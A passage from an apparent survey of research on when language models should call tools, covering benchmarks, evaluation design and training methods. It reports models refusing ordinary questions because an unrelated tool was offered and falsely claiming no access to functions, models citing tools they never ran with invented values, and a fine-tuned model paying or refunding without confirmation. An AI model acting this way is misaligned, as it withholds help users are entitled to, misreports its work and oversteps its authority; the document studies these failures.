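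Llama 3.3 70B fell to 38.0% too, but it called the unneeded tool in 76% of trials. Grok 4.1 Fast called it in 16% of trials and still got every question right, so its needless calls wasted time and money but didn't lower its accuracy. Tests therefore need to measure call rates and correct answers separately.

Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat the tool's scope as a limit on what they may answer. Results from one of the subjects with the heaviest losses support this. The models had a tool for definite integrals but were asked for indefinite ones. Half of the six models scored below about 37% on these questions, although the best model in each subject answered all 50 questions.

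Declining is sometimes right, since a company that gives its assistant only a weather tool may want it to discuss only the weather. But these models had no instruction to use or avoid the tool, so refusing to name an anemometer was unhelpful. A developer who wants a narrow assistant should say so in the system message and change the expected answers to match.

The researchers also asked each question right after a conversation in which the model had used the tool successfully. Of the 1,056 correct answers that had disappeared when the tool became available, 410 came back, but 232 others that had survived were lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only slightly, from 65.6% to 63.2%, because it recovered 74 answers and lost 86 others. Testing only opening questions can therefore miss much of what happens later in a conversation.

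Each question was put to each model only once per condition, and a few subjects contain repeated questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all the answers, including those of three Gemini models. None of this could plausibly explain a 76-point drop on simple factual questions. Scores on live-data questions are less certain, because the judge received only the question and the response and couldn't easily check facts such as the current weather.

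### An instruction that restored many answers

Paturi and colleagues then added an instruction to the system message telling the model that its tools are optional and do not limit which questions it may answer. The instruction also tells the model to use a tool only when the question specifically requires it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge. They call this a one-sentence instruction, although the printed version has four sentences. The table shows its effect on both questions in the pair, in percent.

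| Model | Correct with unneeded tool | With instruction | Called when needed | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4 | 64.4 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4 | 93.8 | 99.2 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 | 93.4 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 72.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 | 83.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 |

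Across the six models, correct answers with the unneeded tool rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, while calls on questions that needed the tool fell from 96.2% to 91.3%. Nearly all of this fall came from GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two models that had no problem to fix.

The instruction had a mixed effect on the questions that needed the tool. GPT-OSS 20B's share of correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, though it called the tool as often as before. Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, and the average over all six models went up. A developer should therefore test such an instruction on each model, with both kinds of question, and leave it out if the model already answers well.

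### Models that call regardless of need

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, July 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of the tasks, the model needs a tool that returns a value contradicting what the model probably remembers, which reveals when the model answers from memory. The other 250 are controls that the model should answer directly, although it has the same tools.

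The headline score is the share of the 750 tasks in which the model called the tool and used the result faithfully. The control tasks don't count towards it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B have similar headline scores (62.6% and 65.3%), but on the control tasks Llama gave a correct answer without a call 8.9% of the time and Qwen 95.2%. Soni's most quoted comparison is between Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. These two are nearly the same size and 89 points apart on the control tasks, but their headline scores (62.6% and 79.0%) are further apart than those of the first pair.

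Soni describes Llama's behaviour as an always-call pattern. On the control tasks, which needed no tool, Llama 3.1 8B called one 98.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 77.7%, while none of the other 17 models exceeded 1.7%. The name is a little misleading for the 70B model, which made a valid call on only 75.8% of the tasks that needed one and so called a tool about as often whether or not the task needed it.

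Llama models behaved similarly on *When2Call* and in the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, so the behavior is unlikely to be a quirk of one test. The comparison with Qwen2.5 72B suggests that the cause is training rather than model size.

The other 17 models missed needed calls more often than they made needless ones, skipping the tool on 12% to 29% of the tasks that needed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, made no needless calls but missed 15.6% of the needed ones. Soni's system message told the models when to call a tool and when to answer directly, and the control tasks may have been easy to recognise. The same models could make more needless calls with a less helpful prompt or with control tasks that look more like ones needing the tool.

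### A test set and its scores

An evaluator can combine these designs, as in the table below. Each row is a group of requests with its own scores, and no single habit, such as always calling a tool or always declining, does well on every row.

| Request | Tools offered | Right response | Scores to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information, with all inputs given | One that fits | Call | Calls made (recall); correct tool and inputs |
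| The same request with a required input removed | The same tool | Ask | Questions about that input; invented inputs |
| A related request for information the tool can't supply | The same tool | Decline | Honest refusals; unsuitable calls; made-up answers |
| Needs outside information | None | Decline | Honest refusals; invented tools; made-up answers |
| The model knows the answer | A related one that doesn't fit | Answer | Correct answers; needless calls |
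| The same question | None | Answer | Correct answers, as a baseline |

*FunctionChat-Bench* (2024), a Korean-language test, has a grading rule that works for the last four rows. A response passes if the model answers from knowledge it really has or explains that it can't help because the request needs outside information that no available tool provides. It fails if the model makes a needless call or claims to have done something it couldn't do. The rule gives only a pass or a fail, so an evaluator should still report the rows separately.

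Each group needs enough items. If a model's true rate is 90%, chance can easily move the measured rate in either direction by around 15 points with 16 items, the number in the leaderboard's relevance category, by about 6 points with 100 items, and by less than 3 points with 500.

Someone should also read a sample of the outputs, because a call that the software fails to recognise looks the same as a decision not to call. Soni left two models out of the main results because they made no clean calls on the tasks that needed tools. In several cases their answers cited a tool they had never run and gave plausible-looking values, which a script that only counted calls would have recorded as decisions not to call.

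Good scores in every row wouldn't show that a model asks permission before it acts. One of Kovalenko and Redchych's fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B averaged 70.0 on the Berkeley leaderboard, compared with 68.7 for the original model. But in 547 simulated shopping tasks, the fine-tuned version paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 64 times, compared with 7 times for the original.

The table also leaves out requests that a tool could handle but the model might answer correctly without it, such as a simple sum. The right response to these requests depends on what the model can do unaided, so an evaluator has to test that first for each model.

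## Measuring calls that the model's own knowledge made unnecessary

One model can need a calculator for a problem that another model can solve without one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had four small open models answer 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times each without tools. They counted a model as needing the calculator for a problem unless all ten of its answers were right. By that standard, Qwen3-8B needed it for 14% of the problems and Llama 3.2 3B for 52%.

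A benchmark that gives each question one label for all models will count some useful calls as needless. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) describes attempts to suppress unneeded calls in Qwen3-4B, scored on a benchmark whose labels don't account for the model's ability. One setting cut the misuse rate from 80% to 43%, but accuracy fell from 81% to 73%. The model did significantly worse on the prompts where the intervention had stopped a call. The paper attributes this to labels based only on the task, since a tool's value can also depend on the model.

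### Labelling need by repeated sampling

To determine which questions a model needs a tool for, an evaluator has it answer each question many times without tools and computes the share of correct answers. If the share reaches a chosen threshold, the evaluator labels the tool unnecessary for that question. The evaluator then offers the tool, lets the model decide whether to call it, and compares the model's calls with the labels.

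A few attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's chance of solving a problem. If the true chance is 50%, the model could easily get anywhere from two to six answers right out of eight. With 1,024 attempts, the share of right answers will usually be within 3 percentage points of the true chance.

The threshold should depend on how bad a call is compared with a wrong answer. In the earlier example, where the tool gave a right answer 90% of the time and a call was a twentieth as bad as a wrong answer, the model should call whenever its own chance of being right is below 85%. A threshold of 50% would count many of those worthwhile calls as needless.

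Cheng and colleagues' standard, which requires all ten attempts to be right, errs the other way. A model with a 95% chance of being right on each attempt would be counted as needing the tool 40% of the time, because it would fail at least once in ten attempts. The standard also gets stricter with more attempts. Averaged over the four models, the share of arithmetic problems that were counted as needing the tool rose from 26% with five attempts to 35% with fifteen. A fixed threshold on the share of right answers avoids this, because extra attempts only make the estimate more precise.

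### Overuse on school mathematics

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues applied this procedure to 16 models and 1,319 school mathematics problems. Each model tried each problem eight times without tools. Problems it solved at least half the time were classed as "simple" for that model, and the rest as "complex". The model then tried every problem eight more times with an optional Python interpreter.

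The table shows nine of the models. SimpleTIR-7B and ReTool-32B learned to use the interpreter through reinforcement learning. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the tool was available. The final column is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size.

| Model | Calls per simple problem | Calls per complex problem | Simple | Complex | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
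| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −4.3 | +5.8 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | −11.5 | +51.0 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | −5.1 | +11.1 | −4.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −5.0 | +28.4 | −2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | +1.9 | +45.2 | +33.3 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 1.20 | 1.83 | +7.1 | +33.5 | +10.0 |
| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 2.90 | −6.3 | −0.8 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.92 | −1.6 | +2.2 | −1.5 |
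| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.58 | −49.2 | −14.4 | −43.2 |

Most models called the interpreter about as often on problems they could solve alone as on problems they couldn't. The six models accessed through a paid API, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.53 calls per simple problem and 0.58 per complex one. With the interpreter available, these six scored an average of 6.8 points lower on simple problems and 29.6 points higher on complex ones. The six general-purpose open models scored 14.5 points lower on simple problems and only 1.5 points higher on complex ones. Two small Llama models did worse on both kinds of problem, so they apparently couldn't use the interpreter well enough to benefit.

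Claude Haiku 4.5 and SimpleTIR-7B were the only models to gain on simple problems. The Claude result is hard to trust because only 360 of the 1,319 problems were simple for it, and its overall accuracy without tools works out to 36%, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 92%. Something other than mathematical ability, such as its answer format, probably lowered Claude's score without tools.

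### Why sorting by a noisy score misleads

Zeng and colleagues used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without tools. This can exaggerate both the losses on simple problems and the gains on complex ones.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and a tool doesn't change that chance. After eight attempts at each problem without the tool, luck alone will put about 64 problems in the simple group, with an average score of 61%, and about 36 in the complex group, with an average of 31%. When the model tries again with the tool, its earlier luck doesn't carry over, and both groups score about 50%. The useless tool seems to lower the score by 11 points on simple problems and raise it by 19 on complex ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect is strong for problems the model solves about half the time and disappears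 for those it always or never solves.

To remove the bias, the evaluator sorts the problems using one set of attempts, then has the model answer them all again without tools. The evaluator compares the tool runs only with this second set. Some problems will still be in the wrong group, but the luck that put them there no longer affects the scores without tools.

Zhang and Long (2026) show how large the effect can be in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, which reanalyses tests of agent skills, folders of instructions that a coding agent can load when needed. The tests had at most three runs per condition, so luck mattered more than it does with eight runs. Where an agent had scored at least 80% without skills, loading them seemed to lower the score by 16.1 points. On runs that Zhang and Long had not used to select these cases, the loss was 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from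 zero.

A rule that loads skills only when the score without them is below 80% appeared to beat always loading them by 2.9 points on the original runs, but by only 0.1 points on the held-out runs. A developer could see a similarly inflated gain by testing a rule like "call the tool only when the model usually fails alone" on the same runs used to label when the tool was needed.

However, regression may explain only part of a pattern. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), questions with low starting accuracy mostly improved and questions with high starting accuracy mostly got worse, as regression predicts. But each family of models also gained in some subjects and lost in others, which regression doesn't explain.

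### How much of the loss is real

The losses that Zeng and colleagues found on simple problems mostly hold up despite this objection. Sorting problems into groups can't change the average over all of them, and 13 of the 15 models with published group sizes scored lower overall when they had the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 and SimpleTIR-7B were again the exceptions.

The group sizes also limit how much luck could have inflated the simple scores, because luck that adds correct answers to the simple group must remove as many from the complex group. GPT-5.2 had 1,260 simple problems and 59 complex ones. Even if its true accuracy on the complex problems was 50%, rather than the measured 11%, its score on the simple ones would be only 1.8 points too high, which is less than the 4.3 points it lost.

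The smaller gains on complex problems are much less certain. Regression could account for all of GPT-5.2's 5.8-point gain on 59 problems and Qwen3-8B's 2.2-point gain on 45, but it can't account for Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 12% to 63%.

The researchers found larger losses on 60 competition problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on the 50 that were simple for it. Regression can't explain that drop either, since the model almost never failed those problems without tools. But many of the groups in this test were tiny, and ReTool-7B had just one simple problem.

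Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's descriptions by a single score without search, so their figures probably also overstate how often search worsened the good descriptions and improved the weaker ones. The rise in the model's average score doesn't have this problem.

Even when a loss is real, the calls may not have caused it. GLM-4.6 made 0.09 calls per simple problem, so at most 9% of its attempts included one. For calls alone to lower its score by 5 points, more than half of those attempts would have had to go from right to wrong. Some of the loss more likely came from having the tool available, as in Paturi and colleagues' experiment, where models with an unneeded tool often failed to answer even though they never called it. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can compare attempts with and without the tool on problems where the model made no calls, although those problems may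 differ from the rest.

Calls can also do harm. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a search returned a wrong identifier, which replaced the correct one the model had remembered and ruined the calculation that followed. In another case, the searches found nothing useful and the model gave no answer, although it had answered correctly from memory without tools.

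They also measured the effect of tools on whole benchmarks, without sorting the questions by difficulty. Tools raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 4.8% to 15.2% on GAIA, a set of tasks that depend heavily on tools, and from 4.0% to 10.5% on questions that combine facts from several documents. On 198 expert-level science questions, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 39.9%. That drop is only ten questions, but accuracy also fell when they let the model reason first and when they used a larger Qwen model.

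### Calls do not fall as knowledge rises

In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues avoided most of the sorting noise by having models answer each school and competition problem 1,024 times without tools. They grouped the problems by the share of right answers, then had the models attempt each one eight times with the interpreter available.

If models called tools according to need, they would have made fewer calls on problems they solved more often unaided, but calls did not fall consistently. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on those it solved more than 90% of the time unaided, and often made none on those it solved less than 20% of the time. The tool helped it most on problems it solved 20–40% of the time unaided, and tended to lower its accuracy on those it solved more than about 80% of the time. The 1,024 attempts leave little noise, so this is better evidence than the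 first experiment that tools can lower accuracy on easy problems.

The models were right over 90% of the time on more than half of the problems, so the middle groups are small, and one had at most five problems. Call rates also seem to depend heavily on the set-up, since Qwen3-8B made only 0.56 calls per simple problem in the first experiment.

Both experiments used mathematics and a Python interpreter, but needless calls also occur with web search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that needless searches are more common in reasoning models and deep research systems, and compound over the turns of a conversation.

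Zeng and colleagues conclude that models underestimate what they know, which they call a "knowledge epistemic illusion". Counting calls can't establish this, because a model might have accurate information about its own ability and still call a tool out of habit, for instance because its training never penalised extra calls.

### Needed or not, called or not

Cheng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They gave their four models a calculator for the 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They sorted the results into four groups by whether the model needed the tool and whether it used it. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made 438 needed calls and 1,526 needless ones, missed 140 needed calls, and rightly made no call on the other 1,896 problems.

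The table gives missed and needless calls as shares of all questions, along with the recall and restraint that follow from the four groups.

| Model and task | Missed calls | Needless calls | Recall | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 3.5% | 38.2% | 76% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, facts | 17.9% | 13.2% | 32% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 14.5% | 12.0% | 30% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, facts | 18.7% | 23.1% | 40% | 66% |
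| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 30.1% | 8.4% | 26% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 15.9% | 14.9% | 43% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, arithmetic | 39.0% | 15.0% | 25% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, facts | 20.1% | 12.7% | 26% | 83% |

Qwen3-8B overused the calculator and underused search. Making it call every tool less often would reduce needless calculator calls but make it miss even more of the searches it needs. A developer would have to correct its use of each tool separately.

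Raw counts of needless and missed calls can mislead. On factual questions, Qwen3-4B's needless calls outnumbered its missed ones, so Cheng and colleagues describe it as overusing search. But it searched on 40% of the questions where it needed to and 34% of those where it didn't, so its calls hardly depended on need. Needless calls outnumbered missed ones mainly because the model could answer most of the questions without searching.

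The strict standard for need inflates the number of missed calls, since one wrong answer in ten is enough for a question to count as needing the tool. A missed call also isn't always a loss, because the label is based on whether the model was reliable alone, not on whether the tool would have helped. Llama 3.2 3B missed the most calls on arithmetic, but a calculator made its multiplication worse in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

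### Where the gap arises

Cheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states to find out why tool calls don't always match the need for them. One classifier predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether it would call it. The first worked fairly well on arithmetic and less well on factual questions, while the second worked well on both. In most mismatches, the first classifier had correctly judged whether the model needed the tool, but the model did the opposite. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap" and attribute most of the failure to the step between recognising the need and making a call.

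The result shows that the model's internal state contains information it could use to better decide when to call a tool, but the model may not "know" that it needs help. Long sums look harder than short ones, so a classifier could predict need from signs of length even if the model has no estimate of its own ability. The classifier was also trained on the need labels, which the model was not given.

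They also found that the two classifiers relied on almost unrelated directions in the model's final layers as it chooses its first word. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same separation, so it isn't confined to small models. But whether the models needed a tool was only loosely related to whether they called one, so classifiers trained to predict the two would probably have differed whatever caused that mismatch.

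Asking the model whether it needs a tool is a poor substitute for measuring need. When the researchers had models answer yes or no before starting the task, the answers agreed only weakly with measured need, with a best correlation of 0.23 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Llama 3.1 8B answered no to all 817 factual questions. The extra question also changed the models' later behavior. On 49% of the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B reversed its decision about whether to call a tool. An evaluator should therefore count calls under the prompt that the product will use.

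### When calls are right but too rare

A model can also call its tools too rarely. Lee, Gillet and colleagues (2026), in *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human–Robot Conversation*, connected real-time voice models from OpenAI and Google to a social robot. The model has to call a tool to look at an object, search the room or get an image from the camera. If someone asks "Does this plant look healthy?", even a very capable model needs the image because it can't answer from parametric knowledge alone.

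Two annotators watched videos of six home scenarios, such as choosing an outfit or finding a place for a lamp, and marked what the robot should do next at each turn. Averaged over the tools, OpenAI's model had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.62, and Google's had 0.84 and 0.60.

These averages overstate the models' recall because they include looking at the person, which the robot does by default when the model calls no other tool. Across the other three tools, OpenAI's model had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50, while Google's had 0.89 and 0.46. Neither model asked for a camera image unnecessarily, but each asked in only about 60% of the cases where it should have. Both looked at an object in fewer than one in five of the cases that required it.

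A model that makes no needless calls but misses half of the needed ones is probably too reluctant to call, and could call more often before needless calls became a serious problem. Lee and colleagues argue that failing to look is an error in this setting, because the person then has to stop and repair the conversation. They suggest penalising this failure in future training.

The study is small, with one video of about two minutes for each scenario and version of the system. Agreement between the annotators was only fair to moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed mainly about whether the robot should search for an object or look at it, so the very low figure for looking at objects is uncertain. The camera figure depends less on that distinction, and both models still missed about four in ten of the images they needed.

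## Training the choice with examples and preference pairs

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal states can contain information about whether it needs a tool, even when the model doesn't act on that information. Training could teach the model to act on it, but most public training data covers only half of the decision.

### What public datasets leave out

In most public tool-use datasets, the model gets a tool and then calls it. Ross and colleagues compared the available sets and found that only one, Glaive v2, included requests that no offered tool fits or that lack a required input. The popular Hermes and APIGen sets had neither. Tool descriptions in such data are almost always followed by calls, so a model trained on it can learn to call a tool just because one is available.

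*HobbyLM* (2026), a paper on a family of small, low-budget models, reports an extreme case of needless calls. A 500-million-parameter model was trained on data that contained only the first call of each conversation. It scored 77.8% on relevance and 15.3% on irrelevance on the Berkeley leaderboard, meaning that when no available function suited the request, it still called one about 85% of the time. The irrelevance score rose to 90.7% when multi-turn conversations made up 21% of the training mix, presumably because they include turns where the assistant replies in text.

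Adding more training examples of the usual kind doesn't reduce mistaken tool calls. In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 to 5,000 ordinary ToolBench examples. The model completed more tasks as the data grew, but its share of invented and unsuitable calls stayed flat or rose slightly.

Newer small models still call tools too readily. *Diagnosing Intrinsic Over-Calling Bias in LLM Agents* (2026) reports how six of them responded to *When2Call*, where 1,295 of the 3,652 items need a call. Qwen3.5-4B called a tool on 2,163 items and Gemma 3 1B on 3,318, so at least 868 of Qwen's calls and 2,023 of Gemma's were needless.

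### Adding examples of asking and declining

Ross and colleagues tested whether better data would fix this. They trained two base models, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 4B and 8B (4 and 8 billion parameters), in three ways each.

The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on public tool-calling data mixed with general chat and question-answering data. The tool data was balanced among single calls, several calls at once, and conversations in which the assistant answers from a tool's results.

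The version with added examples used new training items, built from APIGen in the same way that the test was built from the Berkeley leaderboard. The new items included 2,000 examples each of calling, asking and declining. The best mix had two examples involving calls for every one of asking or declining.

The preference version started with fine-tuning on the existing tool data, then used pairs of responses, each with the right behaviour and a wrong one picked at random. For "Will it rain on Friday?", the preferred response would ask for the city, and the rejected one might call a tool with a made-up city. The training data included more requests that needed a call (4,500) than requests that needed a question or a refusal (3,000 each), to keep the model from becoming too cautious.

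They also added pairs to protect the model's skill at calling tools, in equal proportion to the others. Both responses in these pairs called tools, but only the preferred one did so correctly. The rejected one lacked a required input, had a wrong value or left out one of several calls.

The table gives results in percent. "Correct calls" is the share of user-contributed calling tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard on which the model wrote the right call.

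| Model and training | Right behaviour on *When2Call* | Invented calls with no tools offered | Correct calls | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline | 47.8 | 16 | 57.9 | 41.1 |
| 4B, added examples | 67.8 | 4.3 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| 4B, preference pairs | 69.1 | 1.9 | 54.0 | 77.4 |
| 8B, baseline | 49.1 | 19 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| 8B, added examples | 68.2 | 7.0 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| 8B, preference pairs | 70.0 | 1.2 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

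The added examples made both models much better at avoiding needless calls, but lowered calling accuracy by 6.2 points in the 4B model and 4.7 points in the 8B model. Preference pairs did better than added examples on every measure. With preference pairs, the 8B model kept all of its calling accuracy, while the 4B model was still 3.9 points below its baseline.

We can estimate how much the 4B model's loss in correct calling matters by treating correct calling as recall, although it isn't a pure measure of it, and applying the earlier formula for comparing two models. When half of all requests need a tool, the preference-trained model beats the baseline unless a missed call is more than 9.3 times as bad as a needless one. When 80% need a tool, that limit drops to 2.3.

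Preference training looks even better when models write their own responses. When GPT-4-Turbo classified those responses, the 4B model's F1 score was 48.6 after training on added examples and 64.3 after training on preference pairs. The probability-based scores were only 3 points apart. However, the preference version also used different data, so some of its advantage may come from the extra requests that needed tool calls and the pairs meant to preserve tool calling.

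### Why unrelated examples make a model too cautious

An easy way to produce examples of not calling a tool is to attach random tool descriptions to ordinary questions from a chat dataset. Ross and colleagues tried this on the 4B model. The model's *When2Call* score rose, but it wrote fewer correct calls on the Berkeley leaderboard because it no longer called tools often enough.

The likely reason is that when a randomly paired question has nothing to do with the tools, the model never has to compare what the user wants with what a tool does. It can fit the training data by calling tools less often whenever they are present, and it then also calls them less often for requests that a tool does fit.

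A later round of training for helpfulness made the problem worse. Ross and colleagues don't explain why, but helpfulness data is mostly good text replies, so this training probably gave the models more practice at answering without a call.

Kovalenko and Redchych tried several kinds of negative example when fine-tuning Qwen3-4B. Their first version, trained on stock refusals, answered 374 of 400 simple requests without a call, although each request came with a suitable function. 255 of those replies included a claim that the model had no access to the function.

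Removing 1,751 conversations that contained refusal phrases and limiting first replies without a call to 5% of each public source brought calling accuracy back up from 31.4% to 84.8%. But irrelevance detection dropped to 75.0%, well below the original model's 88.8%, because the filter had removed examples that taught the model to decline along with the bad refusals.

To teach the model to decline tool calls again, the researchers first replaced 10% of their simulated office tasks with tasks whose tool was missing from the list. Irrelevance detection stayed at 75.0% because the model had learned to decline when a tool is absent, whereas the leaderboard tests whether it declines when the tool provided doesn't fit the request.

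They then used 1,500 near misses, each of which gave the model a real request and only tools on a similar topic that couldn't serve it. To exclude cases where a tool might have worked, they had the original model answer each candidate and kept only those it declined. Using these examples raised irrelevance detection to 89.6% and calling accuracy to 86.7%.

The near misses had a serious side effect. In the simulated shop, the version trained on them acted without confirmation 64 times, compared with 24 times for the version trained without them. Kovalenko and Redchych think that contrasting tools that fit with tools that don't made the model more decisive about calling tools but less likely to ask for confirmation first.

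Examples of declining can also teach smaller models to call tools too rarely. On shopping tasks, which used tools it hadn't seen in training, Falcon3-3B made 6.20 calls per task after training on the filtered data, but only 0.01 after training with the missing-tool examples.

### What preference pairs compare

Preference pairs don't always increase restraint. Kovalenko and Redchych continued training the filtered model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using 7,580 pairs that covered 18 kinds of mistake. The largest group, about 1,000 pairs, favoured a tool call over a stock refusal. After DPO, the model scored 69.2% on irrelevance detection, compared with 77.5% after the same amount of extra training without rejected responses.

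Training on the refusal pairs alone had an even stronger effect, cutting irrelevance detection to 36.2% in a variant that directly lowers the probability of the rejected response. Ross and colleagues used pairs that preferred calls on some requests and rejected them on others, which probably explains why their models didn't drift towards calling tools for every request.

Xu and colleagues rank three kinds of response. A correct call is best, and a call with the wrong tool or invented inputs is worst. Requesting different tools or talking to the user instead of making a call falls in between. With this ranking, the model learns to avoid bad calls while still making good ones.

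Their training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they took 10,000 ToolBench tasks, left 4,000 unchanged, replaced the tools in 3,000 and removed an input from the other 3,000. In the second, they sampled ten of the model's attempts at tasks in each round and had GPT-4o sort the responses into the three kinds. They used the sorted responses to build between 14,000 and 19,000 preference pairs for each model.

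The test had 348 solvable tasks and 610 that lacked an input or a suitable tool. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of faulty calls fell from 50.8% to 23.4% with fine-tuning alone and to 14.6% with both fine-tuning and DPO. DPO alone lowered it only to 46.1%, probably because the preference pairs come from the model's own responses, and a model that has never learned to ask questions or change tools will rarely produce those alternatives.

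Most of these tasks were unsolvable, so a model that rarely called tools could score well. Xu and colleagues don't report recall, but they found improvements on the solvable tasks too. With the right documentation supplied, the trained Llama model's calling accuracy rose by 1.7 to 2.8 points on three sets of programming interfaces outside the training data, whereas excessive caution would have lowered it.

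### Teaching a model what it already knows

All of these experiments concern requests that no tool fits or that lack an input the tool needs. They don't train a model to skip the calculator for a sum it can do itself, because the right label for that request depends on whether the particular model can do the sum.

*SMART*, by Qian and colleagues, breaks questions into steps and marks each step as needing a tool or not. The questions cover mathematics, changing facts and vague requests, and the tools are code, web search and asking the user. GPT-4o wrote a short reason for each decision, for example, that a fact changes too quickly to rely on memory. The researchers then fine-tuned five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the annotated solutions.

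On average, tool use fell by 24% and performance rose by 37%. Llama 3.1 70B went from 3.53 calls per math problem to 0.94, and its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 72.5%. But Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) halved its calls on the same problems, and its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 69.8%, below the 72.3% it had scored with no tools.

The training sometimes increased calls. On vague requests, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo made 3.34 calls after training, up from 1.80, and recovered far more of the missing details. On questions about changing facts, all five models averaged between 1.00 and 1.05 calls, which is about right if each question needs one lookup. The models could still have missed some calls despite these averages, and Qian and colleagues don't report recall.

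However, all five models learned from the same labels. *SMART* therefore teaches which steps are hard for language models in general, and some labels will be wrong for a particular model.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, had each model answer every training question several times without tools, then estimated its knowledge from how often its answers agreed or how often they were correct. Measuring agreement requires no answer key, but it can overestimate knowledge. If a model answers seven times out of ten that the greatest common divisor of 957 and 1537 is 87, its estimated knowledge is fairly high even though the correct answer is 29.

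They also compared two ways of using the estimates. In the implicit method, they set a threshold, labelled questions with estimates above it "answer" and those below it "call", and fine-tuned the model on those labels. In the explicit method, the model learns to give a confidence score with its answer, and the developer sets the score below which the tool is called. The implicit method is faster to run, but the model must be retrained whenever the cost of a call changes.

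The table shows Llama 3.1 8B before and after implicit training based on correct answers. Call rates are in brackets. The "random" columns give the expected accuracy if the model called at the same rate but on randomly chosen questions, calculated from its scores when it never called and when it always did.

| Task and tool | Never call | Always call | Before training | Random | After training | Random |
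|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, calculator | 63.0 | 99.0 | 90.3 (75%) | 90.0 | 96.7 (45%) | 79.3 |
| Trivia, document search | 62.5 | 95.8 | 89.5 (78%) | 88.5 | 91.1 (42%) | 76.6 |
| Mathematics, a stronger model | 51.4 | 96.2 | 73.1 (50%) | 73.8 | 93.1 (56%) | 76.3 |

Before training, the model's choices were hardly better than chance on any task. Afterwards they were 14 to 17 points better, so training improved its judgement about when to call and also changed how often it called. Training on agreement worked less well. On trivia, the implicit version reached only 77.0%, with a call rate of 25%.

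Whether this is worth doing still depends on the penalty for a call. Xu and colleagues set it at 0.2 to 0.6 of the value of a right answer, which is high for many products. By the figures in the table, the trained model beats always calling only if the penalty is more than about 0.04 with the calculator, 0.07 with the stronger model and 0.08 with search.

The paper doesn't give a number for recall, but it plots missed and needless calls against the share of training examples that contain a call. As that share rises, missed calls fall and needless ones increase. The total of the two was lowest at a share of 40% for arithmetic and 30% for the other two tasks. That total counts both errors equally, so a developer who considers missed calls worse should use a higher share.

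*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* uses preference pairs for the same purpose. Zeng and colleagues had models attempt each problem in a school mathematics training set 1,024 times, then paired solutions to the same problem. The preferred solution in each pair was correct and made at most one call, while the other made many. Because the preferred solution had to be correct, it should still have used the interpreter on problems that needed it.

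Average calls fell by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, and its accuracy rose by 3%. For Qwen3-8B, calls fell by 22.7% and accuracy rose by 1%. ReTool-32B cut its calls from 2.5 to 0.5 per problem on school mathematics, but only from 3.1 to 2.5 on the 2025 competition problems, where it needed the tool more. Its accuracy rose on both.

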